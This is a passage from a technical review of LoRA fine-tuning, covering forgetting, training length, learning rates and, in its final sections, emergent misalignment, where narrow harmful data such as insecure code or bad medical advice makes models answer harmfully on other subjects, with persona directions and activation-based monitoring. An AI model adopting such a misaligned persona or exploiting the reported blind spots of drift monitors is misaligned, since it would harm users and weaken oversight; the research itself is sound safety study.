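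Engineers can't test every old ability, so it would help to predict forgetting from measurements on the new task alone. Shenfeld and colleagues propose using the KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and reinforcement learning with many settings. At similar scores on the new task, models trained with SFT lost much more of their earlier ability than those trained with reinforcement learning.

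The researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would have taken too much computation with reinforcement learning on language models, so they built a small synthetic test. They trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, and likewise for odd digits, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

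Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 500 checkpoints for each training method. A single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fit both SFT and reinforcement learning, explaining 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). Reversing the order of the two models in the KL formula lowered R² to 0.93. The best measures of weight change reached only 0.58, and changes in activations reached 0.55.

The R² of 0.96 applies only to this small network. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship. Lambert (2026) quotes the 0.96 in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* without mentioning the synthetic test.

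To test whether a smaller KL divergence prevents forgetting or is only correlated with less of it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training labels. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and the odd digits 0.1 in total. Training it to answer "0" for every even digit produces a KL divergence of −ln(0.18), or 1.71 nats, measured with the fine-tuned model first. The closest correct solution removes the odd digits and gives each even digit 0.2, for a KL divergence of only −ln(0.9), or 0.11 nats. When SFT used labels drawn from this closest solution, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the solution it reached, and SFT could reach a similar one if the examples were close to what the model would already produce.

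In a further experiment on science questions, training on the model's own current answers kept it closer to the starting model than training on a fixed set of answers. Including wrong answers in training made little difference. For the software company, this suggests choosing example replies that are in the house style and to which the chat model assigns fairly high probability.

None of these experiments tested rank. In the language-model runs, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs.

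### Where the prediction weakens

*Retaining by Doing* also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but it found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The comparison covered two chat models (1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters), three tasks (instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle) and three training methods: reinforcement learning, SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. Across the 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence and lost accuracy was 0.52, which means a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation.

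KL divergence did separate reinforcement learning from SFT, since reinforcement learning had the smallest KL divergence and the smallest loss of accuracy for both models and all three tasks. But it did not predict which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. The model with the larger KL divergence had forgotten more in only two of six cases. On general knowledge, for example, the 1-billion-parameter model lost 34.6 points after training on its own answers, with a KL divergence of 39. It lost only 28.9 points after training on the larger model's answers, although its KL divergence was 48.

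The two studies' results may differ partly because *Retaining by Doing* pooled tasks that moved the model by very different amounts. After SFT, KL divergence ranged from 3 to 61 on instruction following and general knowledge, but from 797 to 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzle. Values that large are probably totals over whole answers, which would make them depend on answer length too. The synthetic test used one task, one starting network and one-word answers, so its KL divergences were largely comparable.

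Using the logarithm of KL divergence instead of the raw value raises the correlation for the same 18 results only to about 0.62, so scale is only part of the explanation. Measurement error may account for some of the rest, since each KL divergence was estimated from 100 examples. The old tasks also differed. *Retaining by Doing* also tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and a model can lose that ability without losing much general knowledge.

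Padmanabhan and colleagues found even less of a pattern when they compared fine-tuning methods on the same data. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, depending on the model, dataset and old task. Because each correlation was calculated from only six fine-tuned models, none is distinguishable from zero. These results don't refute the relationship, but they show that it is little help in comparing a handful of candidate models.

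KL divergence has better support as a rough warning. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as KL divergence per token increased. Most training settings stayed below 0.3 nats per token.

Other studies suggest that forgetting depends on more than how much a model's outputs change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that output KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting, and that SFT disrupts more of a model's internal circuits than reinforcement learning does. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another. Combining reinforcement learning on the model's own actions, LoRA and a large pretrained model prevented forgetting, but removing any one of the three brought it back. This is some evidence that LoRA can protect old abilities, at least in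 robot control with reinforcement learning.

### Using KL divergence to choose a rank

Suppose the software company trains adapters at ranks 16 and 256, and both reach the same validation loss. The engineers can have the starting model write replies to a few hundred held-out tickets and compute each token's log-probability under the starting model and under each adapted model. For each adapter, the average difference from the starting model estimates the KL divergence. If the estimate is much larger for rank 256, they have a reason to prefer rank 16, or to retrain at rank 256 with a lower learning rate. If the two estimates are close, the engineers have almost no basis for choosing between the ranks.

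KL divergence is measured after training, so the company can't use it to choose a good rank in advance. There is also no safe value that the company could take from another model or task. No study here has shown that KL divergence predicts forgetting when only the rank changes.

A large KL divergence can also be a sign that training succeeded. If the starting model gives long replies to 99% of tickets, any adapter that makes terse replies the norm has to move the model a long way on those tickets, whatever the adapter's rank. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first in the KL formula. Calculated that way, for only the choice between long and terse replies, the divergence is 4.5 nats if long replies fall to 1 in 100 and 9.1 nats if they fall to 1 in 10,000. Customers would hardly notice the further drop that doubles the divergence, and the model's answers to other requests need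 not have changed.

KL divergence on the tickets also can't show whether an adapter has become terse in all other conversations. To find out, the engineers need to measure KL divergence on prompts unlike the tickets, much as Kalajdzievski did with Wikipedia text, and directly test the abilities they most want to keep.

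## Training longer: repeated passes and fresh examples

According to Kalajdzievski's formula, doubling the number of training steps adds about as much forgetting as raising the rank from 8 to 256. The runs behind the formula never repeated an example. The software company has only 5,000 replies, so to train for longer it would have to reuse them or write more.

"Longer" can mean more steps, more passes over the same data or more distinct examples, and these often change together.

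| Distinct examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 32 | 156 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 32 | 1,250 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 32 | 1,250 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,250 |

If a model forgets more after eight epochs than after one epoch on the same 5,000 examples, the cause could be the repetition or just the extra steps. Comparing the eight-epoch run with one epoch on 40,000 examples keeps the number of steps the same.

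### One to eight epochs on 5,000 examples

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples from each of their four customer datasets for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each length was a separate run with its own decaying learning rate. They measured validation loss, the graded task score and the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

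Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs for every model, dataset and method. It then kept rising through eight epochs, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. This is overfitting, in which the model keeps fitting the training examples more closely but predicts new ones less well. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, overfitted faster.

The graded task score did not fall as the loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues say in one place that it held steady or rose through eight epochs, and in another that it did not improve, so the extra epochs probably made little consistent difference. The score also somewhat favours long training, because every training answer had passed the same evaluation, so a model that closely imitates those answers will tend to pass too.

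IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases. The steepest fall that O'Neill and colleagues describe came from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support data. The untuned model scored 0.78, and the score dropped to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. LoRA lowered IFEval scores by similar amounts.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for any length of time causes most of the loss, and that later epochs only add to it. Their support example does not fit this conclusion, since the loss was 0.05 over the first two epochs and 0.39 over the next six. The extraction tasks fit it better, because their IFEval scores were already low and stayed flat with more epochs.

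A model can score lower on IFEval without having lost an ability. For example, a model that has learned to be terse everywhere will fail a request for at least 300 words, even if it can still write that much. Its new behaviour has spread too far, which is a different problem from forgetting but would frustrate users just as much.

At the longest training length, models also scored 0.05 to 0.44 below the untuned model on the other customers' tasks, which they had not trained on. *EvoLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples for up to 32 epochs. Scores on tasks like the training data levelled off at about eight epochs, while scores on other tasks could fall. Models trained for many epochs also gained less from later reinforcement learning.

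### Why loss can rise while behaviour improves

Validation loss depends on the probability of each correct token, but a model's choice between two answers depends only on which is more probable. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) uses this difference to explain why some models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss started to rise. The correct option became less probable, but the probability of the wrong options fell even more. This evidence comes from pretraining, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning.

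Suppose that after two epochs the company's model begins a reply with "Thank" 45% of the time and with the correct "Restart" 40% of the time. After eight epochs, "Restart" has risen to 95%, which lowers the loss on the first token by 0.87 nats. But the model has also become overconfident about details it can't predict, such as product names. At ten such positions, the probability of the correct token has dropped from 0.2 to 0.05, so the loss at each position rises by 1.39 nats. Over a 167-token reply, the average loss rises by 0.08 nats per token even though the greeting has almost disappeared.

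An engineer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have kept the model that greets people.

The two measures sometimes agree. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which fine-tunes models on programming problems, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best on the task. But the test was not very sensitive. On one benchmark of 164 problems, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts was 95.7% after one epoch, 96.3% after two and 95.5% after three, a range of about one problem.

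### Fresh examples against repeated ones

To separate the effect of repeating examples from that of training for more steps, O'Neill and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for 1, 2 and 4 epochs. They used the two 8-billion-parameter models and the three datasets that were large enough. At the same batch size, one pass over 10,000 examples takes as many steps as two passes over 5,000. In all 12 comparisons with matched step counts, training on fresh examples gave a lower validation loss than repeating examples, by an average of 16%.

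Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples also lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 5.9%. However, no run with 10,000 examples had the same number of training steps as a run with 15,000, so some of that gain may come from the extra training.

Training for four epochs was not worthwhile even with more data. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two epochs. IFEval scores fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15. Each score is based on only 50 prompts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

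The value of fresh data also varied by task. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, with one pass over each, lowered the loss by about 20% on the leasing data and 8% on the security data. The reductions were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in pretraining, repeated mathematics text could largely replace fresh text, but repeating Wikipedia text more than twice was much worse than using new articles.

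These comparisons all use loss. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the accuracy of the answers instead and got the opposite result. They trained pretrained-only models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, always for 51,200 steps with one example per step. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The results for Olmo3-7B were:

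| Epochs | Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% |

Accuracy more than doubled as the number of distinct examples fell from 51,200 to 1,600, while validation loss rose. The gains stopped once the model had memorised its training data. The choice of learning rate can't explain the advantage of repetition, because Kopiczko and colleagues used the rate that worked best for a single epoch on all 51,200 examples.

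Much of the improvement came from models learning to end their answers. After one epoch, models ended only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. On the science questions, the one-epoch Olmo model scored 11.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Every training example shows an answer ending, yet models learned to do this less well from 51,200 different examples than from 1,600 repeated ones.

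This is the best evidence here that a model can keep learning a behaviour long after validation loss has started to rise. It doesn't show that the company should train for 32 epochs, because the company's chat model can already end a reply and its training examples are far shorter than the study's. Too much repetition also hurt the smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B. Its score fell from 29.1% at 8 epochs to 12.4% at 128.

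Kopiczko and colleagues also found that repeating 200 examples reduced general knowledge less than training for the same number of steps on fresh examples. This doesn't contradict the IFEval results, because a pretrained-only model has little instruction-following ability from post-training to lose.

More distinct examples can improve answers as well as loss. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT on a larger number of sampled solutions greatly improved general reasoning, although the larger datasets also required more training computation. But *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that accuracy on factual questions peaked at 240 training examples and often fell with more. Whether fresh examples help therefore depends on what they teach and how engineers measure the result.

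### The learning rate over a long run

Some of the damage from long training comes from the learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with a run whose rate decayed. The constant-rate model had a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14), so choosing by validation loss would have favored it. But it scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the decaying-rate model, and its task score was lower too.

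Both runs went through the same examples the same number of times, so repetition can't explain the difference. In one run, the learning rate decayed along a cosine curve, which averages about half the peak. The other run kept the rate constant, so its total learning rate over training was about twice as large and the model could move farther. This was a single pair of runs, but it suggests that engineers who need many epochs should at least let the learning rate decay.

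LoRA has a second schedule built into it. When training changes the two adapter matrices by small amounts δB and δA, their product changes by approximately

δB · A + B · δA.

LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so changes to A have no effect at first. As B grows, each change to A affects the output more, so the effective learning rate rises even if the nominal rate stays constant. By the end of Thinking Machines' full runs, the largest singular value of B was greater than that of A.

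The limit on each weight's change from the capacity section, α · ηT · (a₀ + ηT), gives an idea of how fast this can happen. After T steps, one more step raises the limit by about

α · η · (a₀ + 2ηT).

With a learning rate η of 0.0002 and starting values a₀ of up to 0.016, the increase per step doubles after about 39 steps and reaches five times its initial size by step 156, the end of the company's first epoch. The increase per step grows less than this in real adapters.

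A short LoRA run spends a larger share of its steps in the slow early phase, so it needs a higher nominal learning rate. Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs under roughly 100 steps and 10 times for long runs, but calls the evidence for the higher figure preliminary. One epoch on the company's data is between a short and a long run, and eight epochs is clearly long.

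A learning rate tuned on one epoch may therefore be too high for eight. O'Neill and colleagues used the rates from their one-epoch sweep for every training length, which may have made the longest LoRA runs look worse than they would have with rates tuned for that length. This can't fully explain the fall in IFEval scores, because full fine-tuning has no B matrix and its scores fell by similar amounts.

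### Penalising changes to important weights

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tracked learning and forgetting over many epochs of LoRA training on pretrained-only Llama models. They measured forgetting with the same three kinds of benchmark that Biderman and colleagues used. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy on new problems peaked at around epoch 12, by which time it had lost about 5.5 points on the old tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GSM8K, peaked at epoch 7, after losing about 5.4 points.

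Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss on new data + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ is one of the numbers in A or B, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, Sliwa and colleagues run a batch from each old-task dataset through the model before fine-tuning and square the gradient for each number. The penalty is a simplified version of ½ΔᵀHΔ from the previous section, with one curvature value per trained number.

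Because B starts at zero, the gradient for every entry of A is zero at that point, and so is its Fᵢ. The penalty therefore acts only on B. The measured changes agree with this. The number of entries with an Fᵢ of zero, 2,752,512, is exactly the number in the A matrices, and these entries moved slightly more than under ordinary LoRA. The quarter of B's entries with the highest Fᵢ moved about 110 times less. Keeping B small also limits how much LoRA's effective learning rate grows.

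Sliwa and colleagues compared LaLoRA with a plain penalty that treats every trained parameter as equally important. The table shows settings where the two penalties preserved accuracy on the old tasks about equally well. It lists old-task accuracy first and new-task accuracy second.

| Model and new task | Ordinary LoRA | LaLoRA | Plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 60.9%, 24.8% | 65.7%, 24.9% | 65.7%, 19.1% |
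| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 58.8%, 7.8% | 65.9%, 6.6% | 65.7%, 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 61.6%, 34.9% | 70.6%, 40.9% | 70.0%, 37.6% |

Both penalties kept 5 to 9 points of old-task accuracy that ordinary LoRA lost. The importance estimates clearly helped only in the first row. On MATH, the plain penalty did at least as well, and in the last row the gap is small given that the results are averaged over three runs.

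A lower learning rate might have given much of the same benefit, as it did for full fine-tuning in the previous section. Sliwa and colleagues chose the learning rate for accuracy on the new task and did not test whether a lower one would reduce forgetting. They also applied adapters to only two of the attention matrices in each layer, and models with adapters placed this way usually learn less well.

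The software company's choice of data for estimating Fᵢ would matter a great deal, because the penalty protects the habits that appear in that data, whether or not they are wanted. If the company used the chat model's ordinary replies, the penalty would protect the greetings along with everything else.

### Choosing when to stop

The company wants to remove greetings without losing other abilities, and the lowest validation loss doesn't show when the greetings are gone or when other abilities start to decline. Suppose 20% of replies still open with a greeting after two epochs, when the loss is lowest, 3% after four, and 2% after eight. Going from two epochs to four may be worth a small drop in IFEval, but going on to eight would risk a much larger drop to remove greetings from one more reply in a hundred.

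None of these experiments tracked a specific post-trained habit, such as greeting or refusing, across epochs, so the company would have to count greetings itself. It should count them separately for rare kinds of ticket. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) argues that a fixed number of epochs often ends before a model has learned rare or difficult examples. Adding epochs only while validation performance improved raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on such tasks from 88.2% to 90.1%.

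The company should also train a separate model for each training length it wants to compare, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Two epochs into an eight-epoch run with a cosine schedule, the learning rate is still about 85% of its peak, but by the end of a two-epoch run it is almost zero. A checkpoint saved partway through the longer run may therefore forget more, or behave less consistently, than the final model from a two-epoch run.

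## Narrow training data that changes behaviour broadly

The software company wants terse replies only on support tickets, but its adapter could make the model terse everywhere. Experiments on emergent misalignment study the same problem with harmful data, where a broad change is easy to recognise. After training on one narrow kind of harmful answer, the model may also give harmful answers on other subjects.

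The standard dataset contains 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that has an undisclosed security flaw. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the researchers who discovered the effect trained GPT-4o on such data and found that about 20% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The flawed code can't be the whole cause, because most of the misalignment in the original experiments disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

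### A direction for a misaligned character

One explanation is that the model already represents a reckless or malicious character, and that training strengthens it. Drake and Eberstadt look for this character in the activations. They average a model's activations over misaligned answers, subtract the average over aligned answers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the persona direction, P. If Δ is a fine-tuned model's drift, then

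cos(Δ, P) = Δ · P / ‖Δ‖

is positive for drift towards the misaligned character and negative for drift away from it. The activations of the 32-billion-parameter model they studied have 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction would typically give a value within about 0.014 of zero.

They also intervened on the direction, because it could predict misalignment without causing it. Adding P to the activations of a related model that had not had the same fine-tuning made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the corresponding direction from a model that was already broadly misaligned cut the rate from 21% to 10%. The directions they extracted from different harmful datasets overlapped only partly, so there are probably several related traits rather than one.

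Nadaf found such directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The experiment ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would.

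Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations at every step. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original chat model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the trait existed before the harmful training and that the training used it. It is weaker evidence that removing the directions is a good way to prevent misalignment, because doing so also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect (26.6% compared with 26.7%). A weight change can strengthen a direction in the activations without lying along that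 direction, so an engineer who inspected only the weights could miss this strengthening.

### On insecure code, misalignment fell as rank rose

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code for one epoch, using LoRA at four ranks and full fine-tuning. The adapters covered all the linear layers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions and produced insecure code, and how closely their drift aligned with the persona direction.

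| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Insecure code | cos(Δ, P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | not given |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% | 10.8% | −0.10 |

The second column of percentages matters because models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which lowers the percentages in the first column without making the models any safer. Misalignment fell with rank among prose answers too.

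The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is better established than the trend across ranks, which rests on one run per rank. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank-32 and full fine-tuning runs with several random seeds, and the fully fine-tuned models stayed close to zero every time. They also tried full fine-tuning at three learning rates and for one to three epochs, and the 1.6% figure comes from those runs. The pretrained-only version of the model showed the same contrast, with 1.8% after LoRA and 0.1% after full fine-tuning.

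A cosine of 0.17 is far from chance, but it means that only about 3% of the squared length of the drift lies along the persona direction, P. Drake and Eberstadt also estimated P from LoRA models that had become misaligned, which makes a positive cosine more likely for LoRA. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from P almost as much on secure code (mean cosine −0.065 over four seeds) as on insecure code (−0.073). The negative sign is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning in this setup and is not caused by the flaws in the code.

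Rank had no such effect in smaller models. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

Full fine-tuning did not prevent misalignment from other harmful data. After full fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, 22.1% of the 32-billion-parameter chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. With bad advice, the rate at 7 billion parameters was about 24%. Harmful financial advice gave a rate of 13.9% and harmful extreme sports advice gave 6.4%, both averaged over the chat model and its pretrained-only version. The rates did not rise with how openly harmful the data was, since raters judged the sports data the most explicit of the three and the medical data the least.

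### Reusing a trait or building a narrow solution

Drake and Eberstadt explain the results by what each method can learn. Writing insecure code without comment is an unusual task, and a small adapter has few directions in which to construct a solution for it. The misaligned character makes such code somewhat more likely, so strengthening that character is an easy way to lower the loss, and the character then appears in answers to everything else. A larger adapter, or full fine-tuning, can learn a solution that applies only to code. Giving bad medical advice is itself close to broad misalignment, so a model that learns this task well becomes broadly misaligned whatever the method.

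To test the first step, they measured how the training loss changed as they pushed the starting model's activations along P. The loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction gave a slope of about zero. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so pushing the model further towards the character barely lowered the loss. Removing P from the activations during LoRA training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 4.4%.

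But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial pull towards the misaligned character does not come from the code being insecure. Nadaf found something similar in the 14-billion-parameter model, where the first training step on ordinary chat data shifted the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. The difference between insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material was only about 7% of the effect they shared.

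Steering a model's activations away from P during training can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Nadaf explains that this is consistent with the experiments in which removing the direction helped, because removal sets the component along P to zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can make the component strongly negative. Training can then compensate by strengthening the character, and the compensation remains when the steering stops.

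The small adapters seem to have learned little about writing insecure code, which is a more serious problem for the account. If training strengthened the character because this helped produce insecure code, the adapters should have written more of it. The rank-1 and rank-32 adapters both produced it at a rate of 1.4%, while their misalignment rates differed by a factor of two. In another test, which counted only coherent code, a rank-32 adapter's code was insecure 27.8% of the time, so how much the adapters appear to have learned depends heavily on the measure.

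The insecure-code rate is a poor measure of learning. After full fine-tuning on *secure* code, the model produced insecure code at a rate of 9.7%, almost the same as the 10.8% after training on insecure code. At three of the eight checkpoints, the model trained on secure code had the higher rate. The average security score differed more consistently between the two models, but by the end of training the scores were close, at 32 and 37. The evidence that full fine-tuning built a dedicated solution for insecure code is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not make the model broadly misaligned.

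### Did the adapters train enough?

LoRA usually needs a learning rate at least ten times that of full fine-tuning, but Drake and Eberstadt used 0.00001 for LoRA, half the 0.00002 they used for full fine-tuning. They report a learning-rate sweep only for full fine-tuning. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the best LoRA setting in O'Neill and colleagues' customer-data sweeps converts to about 0.0003 for Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 adapter, 30 times the rate they used. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but the gap is large.

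The fall in misalignment across ranks could also reflect the strength of training as well as the rank. Drake and Eberstadt used the multiplier α/√r, with α = 64 for rank 32 in their main runs, but don't give α for the other ranks. If α was constant, the same rule makes the best learning rate 2.8 times lower at rank 64 than at rank 1. If α rose in proportion to rank, the best rate would be about 23 times lower. In both cases, a fixed learning rate far below the best would have trained the rank-64 adapter more strongly than the rank-1 adapter.

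The rank-1 adapter learned little, as measured by the insecure-code rate, but it still changed the model's activations more than half as far as full fine-tuning did. Its total drift was 88 units, compared with 154 for full fine-tuning.

Weak training alone also cannot explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. After 11 steps of full fine-tuning, the model produced insecure code 3.1% of the time, about the same as the finished rank-8 adapter, but only 0.75% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4% for the adapter. Drake and Eberstadt also ran full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the starting weights. The weakest penalty lowered the insecure-code rate to 1.1%, close to that of the rank-1 adapter, and misalignment was again 0.75%. The insecure-code rate is a poor measure of learning, but these comparisons still suggest that the two methods changed the model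 in different ways.

The rank of the finished weight change does not by itself explain this difference. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the full fine-tuning change. Even with one component per matrix, the model still moved away from the persona direction (cosine about −0.12). Training a rank-1 adapter therefore gives a different solution from reducing a full fine-tuning change to rank 1.

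The evidence lacks a learning-rate sweep at each rank. If a well-tuned rank-1 adapter wrote insecure code as readily as the fully fine-tuned model and was still broadly misaligned, the capacity account would have strong support. If the misalignment disappeared, the trend would be better explained by undertraining than by the adapters' small size.

### In four smaller models, misalignment rose with rank

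Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to detect misalignment during training from a model's activations, and varied the rank to check that their method did not depend on it. They trained four chat models on 1,000 examples for two epochs and asked each one 72 open questions. The rates below exclude refusals, code and incoherent answers.

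| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning, misinformation | Full fine-tuning, financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% | 31% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% | 27% | 34% |

On average, misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Each LoRA figure comes from one run with at most 72 answers, so a rate of 23% has a standard error of about 5 points. The rise from rank 4 to rank 16 is clear, but the further rise at rank 128 could be partly noise and does not appear in Mistral.

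The full fine-tuning figures are averages of three runs, and individual runs ranged from 17% to 37%. These figures and the LoRA figures come from different datasets, so they don't form a single trend. Qwen2.5 7B allows a direct comparison because it was trained both ways on the same misinformation data. It gave misaligned answers 12 to 18% of the time after rank-16 LoRA and 28 to 34% after full fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the model had seemed less susceptible than it was because the LoRA rank was low.

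The paper compares ranks on three datasets (flattering answers, insecure code and bad medical advice) but doesn't specify which one produced the misalignment rates in the table. It was probably the medical advice, because Qwen and Gemma never passed 6% on insecure code in the main runs at rank 16, while the table shows 10% and 19%.

The rank 4 adapters had room for the training data, so a lack of capacity can't explain their low rates. They covered only the query and value matrices, two of the matrices in each attention layer, but on Llama 3.1 8B that is still about 1.7 million trained numbers, which can store about 3.4 million bits at 2 bits each. The 1,000 answers would contain at most about 500,000 bits, even if they averaged 500 tokens. Too little training is again a more likely reason. The usual learning rate was 0.00004, and LoRA took about 60 steps to shift activations that full fine-tuning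 shifted within 10.

Nghiem and colleagues also measured drift, using seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Raising the LoRA rank changed how misaligned the models became but hardly changed the direction of their drift. On the harmful advice, the drift under full fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the drift under LoRA.

Harmless data can also move a model along that shared direction, so the direction is not specific to misalignment. A matched test compared two versions of each model, one trained on reckless answers about extreme sports and the other on safe answers to the same prompts. For Llama, the safe data produced 72% as much drift as the reckless data, but none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 22% after the reckless data. A warning based on the size of the drift would therefore have flagged both versions.

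### Why the trends point in opposite directions

The two rank comparisons differ in almost everything except the question.

| | Misalignment fell with rank | Misalignment rose with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 32B | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Data | 6,000 examples of insecure code | 1,000 examples, probably medical advice |
| Ranks | 1 to 64 | 4 to 128 |
| Adapted matrices | All linear layers | Query and value only |
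| Multiplier | α/√r | α/r |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.00001 | Usually 0.00004 |

The conflict most likely comes from the type of data. A model that learns to give bad medical advice has learned to give harmful advice to people who ask for help, and many of the open questions also invite advice, so anything that helps it learn the task, including a higher rank, should increase misalignment. With insecure code, a model can learn the task completely without behaving badly in conversation, so learning it better need not increase misalignment and might reduce it. This explanation fits Drake and Eberstadt's account but does not require their claim that small adapters reuse an existing character.

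The experiments agree where they overlap. Both found high misalignment after full fine-tuning of 7-billion-parameter models on harmful advice, and little after LoRA on insecure code in Qwen2.5 7B. Nadaf also tested 14-billion-parameter models. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for controls trained on the same code framed as teaching material. At that size, the insecure code therefore had no harmful effect beyond that of its control. These findings are consistent with the flat results in the smaller Qwen models.

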